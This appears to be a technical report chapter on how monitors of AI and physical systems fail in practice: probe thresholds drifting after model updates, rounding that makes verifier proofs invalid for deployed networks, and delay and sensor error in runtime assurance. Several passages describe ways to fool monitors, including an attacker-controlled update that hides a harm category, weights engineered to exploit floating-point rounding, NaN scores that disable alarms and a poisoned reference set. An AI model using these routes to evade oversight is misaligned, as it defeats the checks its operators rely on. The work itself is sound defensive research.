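An update to the model can change the scores even if users send the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. They then replaced the model with its successor and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates of public models, two of them also on a second dataset, making 18 cases. They averaged each case's results over five versions of the probe and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets.

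The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between these limits in seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows eight of these cases.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
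| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruct stage | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last instruct stage | 1.1 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |
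| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

A base model has only learned to continue text, and an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions. The largest rise came when the instruct version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, taking the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives 17.4 rather than 15.0 because it averages the ratios from the individual splits.)

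Suppose this probe screened the million requests a day from the earlier example, 100 of them harmful. It would raise about 10,100 false alarms and 40 true ones a day before the update, and about 151,200 false alarms and 79 true ones after it. A reviewer would then read about 1,900 false alarms for every true one, up from about 255, though AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

The later update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the instruct model had the opposite effect. False alarms almost disappeared, but the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before. Operators who welcome fewer false alarms would be unlikely to investigate the change.

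The probes stayed stable through the last two training stages of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3, another openly documented model, with false-positive rates changing by between −22% and +6%. This fits the idea that later adjustments to an instruct model change the scores less than the initial conversion from a base model does. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study that found such a pattern.

In an initial set of nine cases, mostly conversions from base to instruct models, the false-positive rate doubled in eight. In a later set, mostly updates to instruct models, it doubled in two and more than halved in one. These results cannot confirm that the type of update explains the difference, because the prompt format also differed between the sets. Every model in the initial set received plain text, while the instruct models in the later set received prompts in their usual chat format. Three of the later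 updates also changed the chat format or its default text, including both that doubled the rate.

The count of ten in 18 is not a reliable estimate of how often updates disrupt monitors. Shire and Kim fixed a selection rule in advance only for the later set, and they chose the limits of doubling and halving after seeing some results. In four of the ten cases, the uncertainty range included increases smaller than a doubling. When they set thresholds for a 5% rate instead, the rate no longer doubled in five of the ten cases, though all five had been fairly close to the limit. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

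The problem also affects nonlinear probes. When Shire and Kim used a small neural network as the probe, its false-positive rate doubled in seven of the nine initial cases. False positives also rose on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After the Mistral conversion, a probe on one of the middle layers flagged 48.0% of 250 such prompts, up from 5.3%.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral base model themselves to compare the effects of different training data. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate in the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times with safety data. The safety training had moved the activations of harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. There was only one training run on each dataset, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that safety training can disrupt a monitor more than ordinary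 training does.

### What explains the change

Changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explain most of the change in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim's two-moment model uses only these quantities. It converts each old score $x$ into

$$\tilde x=\mu_1+(x-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those after it. The predicted false-positive rate is the share of converted scores that reach the old threshold.

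For the later set of updates, the two-moment model estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. A simpler version that ignored the change in spread did so in 73.0%. Many of these combinations were easy to estimate because the rate had barely changed. Among the 22 where it had changed noticeably, the figures were 77.3% for the two-moment model and 40.9% for the simpler version. The two-moment model takes the new mean and spread from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates, so it can explain a change after an update but cannot forecast it.

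Shire and Kim recorded their success criteria for this model before scoring the test data. Across the whole study, they recorded 107 predictions in their own repository. Of these, 69 held, 32 failed and six had no clear result. Most of the failed predictions overestimated an effect. For example, they expected longer training to cause more damage, but the probes were furthest off target after only 25 steps. They also expected the two-moment model to work in at least 80% of tests where they shifted all scores artificially. It worked in 65.6%, and every miss followed a downward shift. They had proposed that an unusually long upper tail of scores would explain the misses, but the data did not support this.

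### Checking and resetting the threshold

An operator who has kept the harmless calibration prompts can run them through the updated model and estimate the new false-positive rate. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check compares the normal-distribution formula before and after the update:

$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\bigr)}{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\bigr)}.$$

The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, a rise of 0.5 with a 20% wider spread gives $G=6.4$. The check needs no new labels, because the operator already knows that the stored prompts are harmless.

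Shire and Kim compared it with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the initial set. A combination counted as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. The AUROC rule in the table raises an alarm if AUROC drops by 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
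| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the stored prompts above the threshold works about as well as the formula. Counting still produces errors, partly because only about ten of 1,000 calibration prompts exceed a 1% threshold, so chance strongly affects the count. The general test also flags nearly half of the harmless changes. These checks suit model updates, which happen at a definite time, whereas gradual changes in traffic require continuous testing.

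If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can rescore the same prompts after the update and choose a new threshold. In all nine initial cases, this returned the average rate to within 2% of its target, but it may not restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral conversion, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. In the million-request example, the reset would remove about 141,000 false alarms a day and leave about 35 true alarms. The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. If the operator had calibrated on curated instructions, as in the jailbreak study, resetting on the same instructions would repeat the original error.

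Another repair, called realignment, converts the new model's activations back into the form that the old probe expects. It preserved the ranking, which had not been the problem, but in the initial set the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with one conversion method and in six with another.

An operator without stored prompts could adjust the threshold so that the same share of live traffic scores above it before and after the update. This works if the proportion of harmful requests also stays constant. If that proportion rises, the additional harmful requests push the threshold up, and the monitor becomes less sensitive. When Shire and Kim raised the proportion from 1% to 5%, detection on one of the two datasets fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

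Contamination of the stored reference prompts carries a similar risk. With a 1% threshold, only ten of 1,000 reference prompts can score above it. If ten high-scoring harmful prompts get into the set, they take all ten places, and the new threshold ends up above every harmless prompt. In the tests, the monitor then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An operator should therefore control who can change the reference set.

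A check that uses only harmless prompts can also miss a loss of detection. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without setting off either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the loss, but Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attacks. The test covers only the categories in the set, and an attacker who knew the prompts might be able to avoid it.

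## Does a proof or test of a classifier hold for the copy that runs?

A monitor can behave differently from the version that engineers proved or tested, even if the traffic and the model stay the same. Proofs usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, and tests run the classifier in one configuration. The deployed copy rounds after almost every operation, in a way that depends on the hardware, the software and even the other requests it is processing. These rounding differences rarely change an ordinary classifier's result on a fixed input, but they can change it completely if someone built the classifier to exploit rounding.

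### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The double-precision format keeps 53. From $2^{53}$ upwards it can represent only every second whole number, so the computer rounds $2^{53}+1$ to $2^{53}$. The order of the additions then matters, as in this example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025):

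$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

AI models mostly run in formats with fewer digits, where the same loss occurs with much smaller numbers.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Smallest whole number to which adding 1 has no effect | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 53 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| Single precision | 24 | 16,777,216 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
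| Half precision | 11 | 2,048 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Each output of a network layer is a sum of many products, often thousands. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) can split a long sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and then combine the results. The split affects the rounding. For example, $2^{53}+1+1-2^{53}$ is exactly 2, but adding from left to right in double precision gives 0. Splitting the sum into two halves, $(2^{53}+1)+(1-2^{53})$, gives 1 in the same precision.

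Companies that serve language models process several users' requests together in a batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, explain that the size of the batch affects how the serving software carries out each operation, including how it splits sums. Another user's request can therefore change the last digits of a model's activations. When the researchers changed only the load on one widely used serving program, the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

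### A proof about a different function

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network. The property is usually robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given one gets the same classification. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier can be sound about the network on paper and unsound about the one that runs:

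1. The verifier puts bounds on $f(x)$, the output that the network would have if it computed with real numbers. A careful verifier gets these bounds right even though it uses floating point itself, because it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness.
2. The deployed network computes a different function, $r(x;\mathcal E)$, where $\mathcal E$ is the environment: the number format, the order of additions, and everything else in the hardware and software that affects the result. If the order varies from run to run, $r$ is a set of possible outputs.
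3. Practical soundness requires bounds that contain every value in this set. Bounds on $f$ need not do so, because $r$ generally differs from $f$.

Suppose a verifier computes $(1+1)+2^{53}$. Both additions are exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both $2^{53}+2$. A deployed copy that starts with $2^{53}$ and adds each 1 separately loses both to rounding and ends with $2^{53}$, which is outside the bounds. A verifier with exact arithmetic would produce the same bounds, because it would still be analysing $f$.

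Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier's bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the network. If the order is unknown, the verifier needs to find the order that gives the lowest or highest output. Sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it in general is computationally intractable.

A test of real verifiers used altered versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, with hidden components that respond to the number format or the order in which numbers are added. The altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. With the same software and GPU, one of them scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

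The researchers ran eight verifiers on 100 images for each network. A verifier passed if it never certified an image whose classification the hidden component could change.

| Verifiers | Component responds to number format | Responds to order, easiest version | Responds to order, harder version | Responds to order, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
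| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder version to luck, since some of these verifiers use wider bounds that happened to include the bad output.

The hardest version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, so the verifiers missed a possible order of additions that nobody had observed. The component that responds to the number format is more worrying in practice, because it misbehaved whenever the network ran in the chosen format. Most of the verifiers ran in double precision, while deployed networks usually run in single precision or lower.

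Earlier work had found false proofs for networks that nobody had tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two ordinary image classifiers and dimmed real images until MIPVerify could only just prove the networks robust on them. They then searched nearby for an image that the running network classified differently. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with handwritten digits and 66 with small colour photographs.

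These counterexamples required images at the limit of what the verifier could prove. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so it gave no false proofs for the dimmed images. Jia and Rinard could mislead CROWN only by building a network for that purpose. Szász and colleagues removed the need for a special input by using hidden components.

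### Accidental differences in activation probes

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much ordinary configuration changes affect activation probes. Khatri used three language models with four to eight billion parameters, batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and three number formats (single precision, half precision and bfloat16), and trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Each probe learned from activations in one configuration and then classified the same test texts in the others.

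When the probes read the last token of the prompt, changing the configuration shifted their accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points. But accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change, because new errors can replace old ones. Khatri therefore also compared individual verdicts from last-layer probes between pairs of runs on the same prompts.

| Token that the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all cases | Verdicts changed, same text in both runs | Verdicts changed, different text |
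|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.076% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.9% |

The last two columns separate cases by whether the model generated the same text in both runs, as far as the recorded tokens show. In the first row, the probe ran on an identical prompt in every case, and any differences in the text came later.

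The number format strongly affected how often verdicts changed. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed 0.14% of verdicts at the prompt, about eight times as many as in half precision. This matches the difference in rounding error, which is eight times larger in bfloat16 because it has three fewer binary digits of precision. In single precision, no verdict changed in 201,960 evaluations.

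Most of the changed verdicts came from changes in the generated text. A language model picks each token from more than 100,000 candidates, and the top two often have almost equal scores, so a rounding error can reverse their order. The next token then depends on different text, and the two runs diverge further. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token the runs differed in 25%. A probe is more stable because most of its scores are far from the threshold.

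The probes were about as accurate on the changed texts as on the unchanged ones, and about as many verdicts switched to positive as to negative. Khatri's labels described the prompt, so the correct answer was the same in both runs. A safety monitor that reads the model's output could be right to give different verdicts, because one version of the text might be harmful and the other harmless. Even so, testing such a monitor in one configuration would not cover everything the model writes in another.

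If 0.076% of verdicts changed in the earlier example of a million requests a day, about 760 requests a day would get a different result. The true number could be higher. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work at low false-positive rates on harder cases, where more scores may be close to the threshold. The tasks in the study were easy, and production systems often use larger batches than 16. The study has a single author, and its result for single precision may depend on the GPUs and software used.

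### Why accidental rounding is mild and engineered rounding is not

Both sets of findings follow from the same inequality. Let $s$ be a classifier's score in real arithmetic, $\hat s$ the score that the running copy computes, and $E$ a limit on the rounding error, so that $|\hat s-s|\le E$. If $T$ is the threshold, the two versions agree whenever

$$|s-T|>E.$$

In an ordinary network, $E$ is small and few scores are within $E$ of the threshold. Someone who controls the weights can make $E$ as large as they need while leaving $s$ almost unchanged, and then the proof about $s$ guarantees nothing about $\hat s$.

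*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a certifier, a type of verifier that uses conservative bounds, that had been proved correct for real arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray searched for nearby images that would refute its certificates at the usual distances and found none. Specially constructed images did produce false certificates on the same classifiers, but at distances of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice.

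Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a large constant to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the constant's effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In floating point, the large values cause rounding errors that the subtraction does not remove, which made the total rounding error about a million times larger. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. The same alteration to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of all certificates issued for each network. The search could have missed some, so the true numbers may be higher.

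How far an operator can rely on a proof or test therefore depends on where the weights came from. An operator that trained its own classifier mainly has to consider accidental rounding. An operator that downloads one from an untrusted source cannot rely on a proof over real numbers, or on a test in a different environment from the one where the classifier will run.

### A score that is not a number

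Khatri had to exclude Gemma-3-4B in half precision because some of its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. These values become infinity, and a later step, such as subtracting infinity from infinity, gives "not a number" (NaN). Arithmetic with NaN gives NaN again, so it spreads through the network. At three of the four layers that Khatri recorded, every activation vector contained only NaN, whatever the prompt or batch size.

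A probe that reads these activations also computes a score of NaN. Under the standard rules of floating point, any comparison of NaN using <, ≤, > or ≥ is false. A monitor that raises an alarm only when "score > threshold" is true will therefore never raise one, and every harmful request will pass. A monitor that lets a request through only when "score ≤ threshold" is true would stop every request. The two rules are equivalent for real numbers, so a proof that assumes real arithmetic will not reveal this difference.

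In a cascade like the one Kramár and colleagues built, all three conditions (below the lower threshold, between the two, and above the upper one) would be false, so the result would depend on which action the programmer had made the default.

Gemma's own output was also meaningless in this configuration, so an operator would probably have noticed the failure. It would be harder to notice if the monitor were a separate model, because the main model could keep answering normally while the monitor approved everything, and harder still if only unusual requests produced NaN. The monitor should check that the score is a finite number and treat any other value as a fault, which takes very little work to add.

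### Making the running copy match, and what it costs

One way to reduce the difference is to use batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if it gives a request the same output regardless of the other requests in the batch and the request's position among them. Such a kernel usually adds numbers in one fixed order, even when another order would be faster.

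Estimates of how much deterministic modes slow a model's output vary widely. Xin and colleagues measured these modes in two popular serving programs. One program took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as it did with standard settings, and the other took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one of eleven requests in a batch needed a reproducible answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and its throughput fell by 56%.

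Newer methods are much faster. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fix the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Their method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant and reports 5.4% to 6.9% more latency in tests with batches of four. Both sets of figures come from the methods' developers.

Batch invariance makes a test repeatable, but a new GPU or software version can still change the results. Batch invariance also doesn't disable a hidden component that responds to the number format. For monitors that read generated text, Khatri suggests running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before probing it. This makes the probe's result for a given text repeatable, but it takes extra computation, and the model may still write a different text next time. Single precision would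 also have prevented the changes in Khatri's tests, but it takes twice as much memory as the 16-bit formats, and two of the models no longer fitted on the GPU used for the other runs.

A second approach is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Adding such numbers is exact if the total stays within range, so the order no longer matters. Jia and Rinard describe a related method that works even when the hardware uses floating point. If all activations are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0s_1$. Suppose the hardware's error is at most $E$. If

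$$s_0s_1>2E,$$

the computed sum is less than half a step from the exact one, and rounding it to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. The price is coarser weights and activations, which can make the network less accurate. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied the robust training and verification of such networks much less than those of ordinary ones.

The third approach is to verify the network as it will run. Murray's certifier does this for a given input $x$ by subtracting the possible rounding error from the margin, here the difference between the scores of the winning class and a competing one. If $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the running network computes, the certifier requires

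$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-(E_x+E_\varepsilon)>0$$

for every competing class. Here $L$ limits how fast the margin can change in real arithmetic, $\varepsilon$ is the distance within which the classification must stay the same, $E_x$ limits the rounding error at $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ limits it at any input within that distance. The limits hold for any order of additions, so the certifier does not need to know how the hardware splits its sums.

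The stricter condition certifies fewer inputs. The table gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and Murray's method certifies. The last two columns show how much of this share remains after allowing for single-precision rounding, for Murray's method and for GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also accounts for rounding.

| Test images | Real arithmetic | Single precision | Share kept, Murray | Share kept, GPUPoly |
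|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.31% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 79.08% | 99.4% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95% | 27.52% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 75.37% | 75.01% | 99.5% | 70.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.25% | 70.06% | 98.3% | 1.3% |

These results use extra measurements of the network running in double precision, made before deployment. Without them, the certified share for the photographs would be 17.0% instead of 27.5%. The loss also increases with the size of the network. On a physics dataset, making the hidden layers eight times as wide raised it from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, although the extra measurements recovered about four fifths of it.

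Murray's method certifies nothing in half precision, where the possible errors are too large, and nothing for the altered networks. It covers only simple networks, far smaller than the language models whose activations a probe reads. Murray had a computer check the proofs, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate program that has not been proved correct.

For a probe on a large model, the practical alternative is to test the deployed configuration directly, by running the same inputs through the tested and deployed versions and counting the verdicts that differ. By the calculation used earlier for thresholds, about 3,000 independent inputs with no differences would support a rate of differing verdicts below 0.1% at 95% confidence. The result would not rule out a hidden component that responds to some other configuration, so the operator would have to repeat the comparison for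 every format, batch size and type of hardware in use.

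## How do delay and sensor error weaken a monitor's safety guarantee?

A monitor can compute its score correctly and still act too late. For physical machines, engineers often guard against this with runtime assurance. A monitor lets an unverified controller run the machine, but hands control to a simple, trusted controller before the machine reaches a state from which the trusted one could not recover. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Its safety proof assumes that the monitor knows the machine's true state and switches instantly.

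### The guarantee and its premises

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes Simplex using two sets of states. The safe region excludes accidents such as collisions. The recovery region, which lies inside it, contains the states from which the trusted controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor switches controllers at the boundary of the recovery region. The Boeing 777 similarly has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the simpler control laws of the 747.

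The proof has three steps:

1. The machine starts in the recovery region.
2. As long as it stays there, the trusted controller could take over and keep it safe.
3. The monitor switches at the boundary at the latest, so the trusted controller always takes over from a state it can handle.

The proof assumes that the monitor knows the true state, that the switch is instantaneous, that the model defining the recovery region is correct, and that the trusted controller works. It assumes nothing about the unverified controller, which could be a large neural network.

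The monitor has to check the recovery region because detecting the accident itself would be too late to prevent it. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a program can stop when it detects a violation, but a physical system cannot go back and try something else. A rule that a car must stay at least one foot away from other cars therefore has to become a rule about its stopping distance.

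### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the trusted controller brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs $v^2/2a = 400/12 = 33.3$ m to stop, so an ideal monitor would trigger braking at that distance from the obstacle.

A real monitor has to brake earlier. Suppose its range sensor can be wrong by 1.5 m, it takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the reading that triggers them. In the worst case, a reading just above the threshold is 1.5 m too long. The car travels another 2 m before the next reading and 6 m more before the brakes take effect. The threshold therefore has to be

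$$\frac{v^2}{2a}+v\,(t_{\text{delay}}+t_{\text{sampling}})+e=33.3+6+2+1.5=42.8\text{ m}.$$

If the engineers kept the ideal threshold, the car could be 9.5 m short of the distance it needs to stop. A car that is $s$ metres short hits the obstacle at a speed of $\sqrt{2as}$, which here is 10.7 m/s, more than half its original speed. Because of the square root, even small shortfalls matter, and the range error alone would cause a collision at 4.2 m/s.

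| Speed | Ideal threshold | Allowance for delay and sampling | Allowance for range error | Real threshold | Worst impact speed with the ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 4 m | 1.5 m | 13.8 m | 8.1 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 8 m | 1.5 m | 42.8 m | 10.7 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 75.0 m | 12 m | 1.5 m | 88.5 m | 12.7 m/s |

The allowances are largest at high speed, but ignoring them removes a greater share of the braking distance at low speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s could hit the obstacle at 81% of that speed.

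Filtering the range readings would add to the delay. A filter as slow as the one in the pressure example, which took 1.65 seconds, would add 33 m to the threshold at 20 m/s, nearly doubling it.

These allowances do not cover the other two premises. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop even with perfect sensors and no delay. With the 42.8 m threshold, it could still hit the obstacle at 11.5 m/s. No threshold can guarantee that the car stops in time if the brakes fail.

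### The cost of acting early

A higher threshold makes the monitor intervene in stops that the main controller would have handled safely. Suppose the main controller starts braking at 5 m/s² when the car is 42 m from the obstacle. The car needs 40 m to stop, which leaves 2 m to spare. The ideal monitor never intervenes, because at every point the car still has room to stop at 6 m/s². The real monitor intervenes in every such stop, even if its range readings overstate the distance by up to 1.5 m.

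To avoid these interventions, the main controller has to brake earlier and more gently. If it brakes at a constant rate and again stops 2 m short, it can brake at no more than about 3.1 m/s², even when the range readings are accurate, so it has to start braking about 67 m away instead of 42 m. The monitor's delay and sensor error therefore affect ordinary driving as well as emergencies.

Needless interventions can also be dangerous. Jackson and colleagues say that emergency braking on a motorway with no obstacle ahead is clearly unacceptable. They also doubt that handing control to a human driver is a good alternative, because people become less vigilant when they only supervise.

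### Getting more out of inaccurate readings

The braking monitor treats every reading as if it had the largest possible error. A monitor can often improve on this worst-case assumption by combining readings, because part of a sensor's error stays the same from one reading to the next. *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) divides the error into a fixed but unknown offset and a random part that changes with each reading. Manufacturers' data sheets routinely give limits for both.

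Suppose a drone has to stay between 2 and 5 m above the ground. Its height sensor has an offset of up to 0.5 m in either direction and a random error of up to 0.5 m. It reads 5.7 m and later 1.4 m. Each reading is less than 1 m outside the permitted range, so neither proves a violation by itself. Together they do:

1. If the drone was at a permitted height at the first reading, the sensor read at least 0.7 m too high. The random error explains at most 0.5 m of this, so the offset is at least +0.2 m.
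2. If it was at a permitted height at the second reading, the sensor read at least 0.6 m too low, so the offset is at most −0.1 m.
3. No offset satisfies both conditions, so the drone left the permitted range at least once.

The paper's method translates the readings, the error limits and the safety rule into constraints, and a solver checks whether any true history satisfies them all. The verdict is "satisfied", "violated" or "inconclusive". The paper proves that a definite verdict is always correct and that the monitor reports "inconclusive" only if the readings are compatible with both outcomes. This checking problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, though a small example with five time steps took 9.4 milliseconds on a desktop processor.

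The same approach works for delays. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) divides the delay between an event and its observation into a constant latency and a varying part called jitter. In its example, event *a* must happen within 10 milliseconds, and event *b* must not happen within 20. The monitor observes *a* at 17.3 milliseconds and *b* at 27.1. If the system obeyed both rules, the delay was at least 7.3 milliseconds for *a* and at most 7.1 for *b*. These delays cannot both occur if jitter is below 0.2 milliseconds, so the monitor can then report a violation without knowing the latency. The method assumes that jitter never changes the order of events and, for simplicity, that clocks do not drift. Fränzle and colleagues suggest combining it with methods for inaccurate measurements, which a monitor like the one in the car would need.

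Errors can also accumulate when a monitor calculates with its readings. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that tracks its position by adding up its movements. Each measured distance has a constant calibration error of up to 0.9 units and a random error of up to 0.1. Suppose the robot makes ten moves forward and ten back. Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, adds up the errors from all twenty moves and gives an uncertainty of ±20 units. However, the calibration error affects forward and backward moves equally, so it cancels out. The paper's method includes this cancellation in the calculation by representing each source of error with its own symbol, and gives ±2 units.

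A monitor on a running robot must also give an immediate verdict with limited memory. In the example, it raises an alarm only if more than 65% of the range of possible positions lies beyond the limit. This rule avoids inconclusive verdicts but loses the safety guarantee, because the robot may be beyond the limit when only half of the range is, and the monitor would then raise no alarm. A cautious monitor would raise an alarm if any of the range lay beyond the limit, but it would have more false alarms.

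Analysing the complete recording afterwards can reveal violations that the live monitor missed. In one recording, the robot could have been within the limits at the first point only if the calibration error was positive, but a positive error contradicted the measurement at the fifth point. However, the analysis is slow, and the solver did not finish within an hour on a recording of about 5,500 events from a car's emissions test.

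The emissions test also showed that small errors matter near a limit. The rules allow speeds above 145 km/h for at most 3% of motorway driving. The car often drove close to 140 km/h, so even a little simulated noise could make the live monitor reject a valid test drive.

All these methods assume that the stated error limits are correct. A peer reviewer of *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* asked how the limits are known, and whether the approach is still sound if they are guesses. The published paper treats the data sheet as a contract between the manufacturer and the monitor's designer, and its conclusions hold only if the sensor meets it. If the drone sensor's random error could reach 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m, for example, an offset between 0 and +0.1 m would explain both readings, so they would no longer prove a violation.

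### Checking the model while the system runs

A safety proof about a model protects the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes monitors that check whether the system still behaves like the model. After engineers prove that the model is safe, a theorem prover derives a condition on successive measurements that holds only if the model could have produced the change between them. If the condition fails, the proof no longer applies and the monitor starts a fallback.

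Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let $m$ be the maximum level, $x$ the current level and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions of the controller. The controller may choose any net inflow $f$ that satisfies

$$f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},$$

up to the pipe's capacity of 1 litre per second. Even if the inflow continues for the whole interval, the level cannot exceed $m$. The proof therefore allows for the time between decisions, but it assumes that the controller knows the exact level.

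Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the controller makes a decision every second. At a reading of 99.5 litres, it may choose an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. If the sensor reads 0.3 litres too low, the tank contains 99.8 litres and this inflow will make it overflow. A controller that allows for this error would limit the inflow to 0.2 litres per second.

The monitor can also detect faults that the model leaves out. If the controller sets an inflow of 0.2 litres per second but the level rises by 0.6 litres in one second, water must be coming from somewhere else. The monitor can start draining the tank in time if there is plenty of room left, but if the tank held 99.7 litres before the rise, it would overflow before the next measurement.

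Mitsch and Platzer state that guaranteeing the fallback starts early enough requires a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Without that limit, the monitor can detect deviations only when it takes measurements. In their 2018 paper, they prove that a fallback can correct an unsafe command, because the monitor can discard the command before it takes effect. Their corresponding theorem for physical deviations assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that matched the model, but the monitor discovers the deviation only at the next measurement.

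The braking car has the same problem. On the wet road, its speed would fall by only 0.4 m/s between readings instead of the expected 0.6 m/s. The monitor could detect this only after braking had begun, when the car might already be too close to stop in time.

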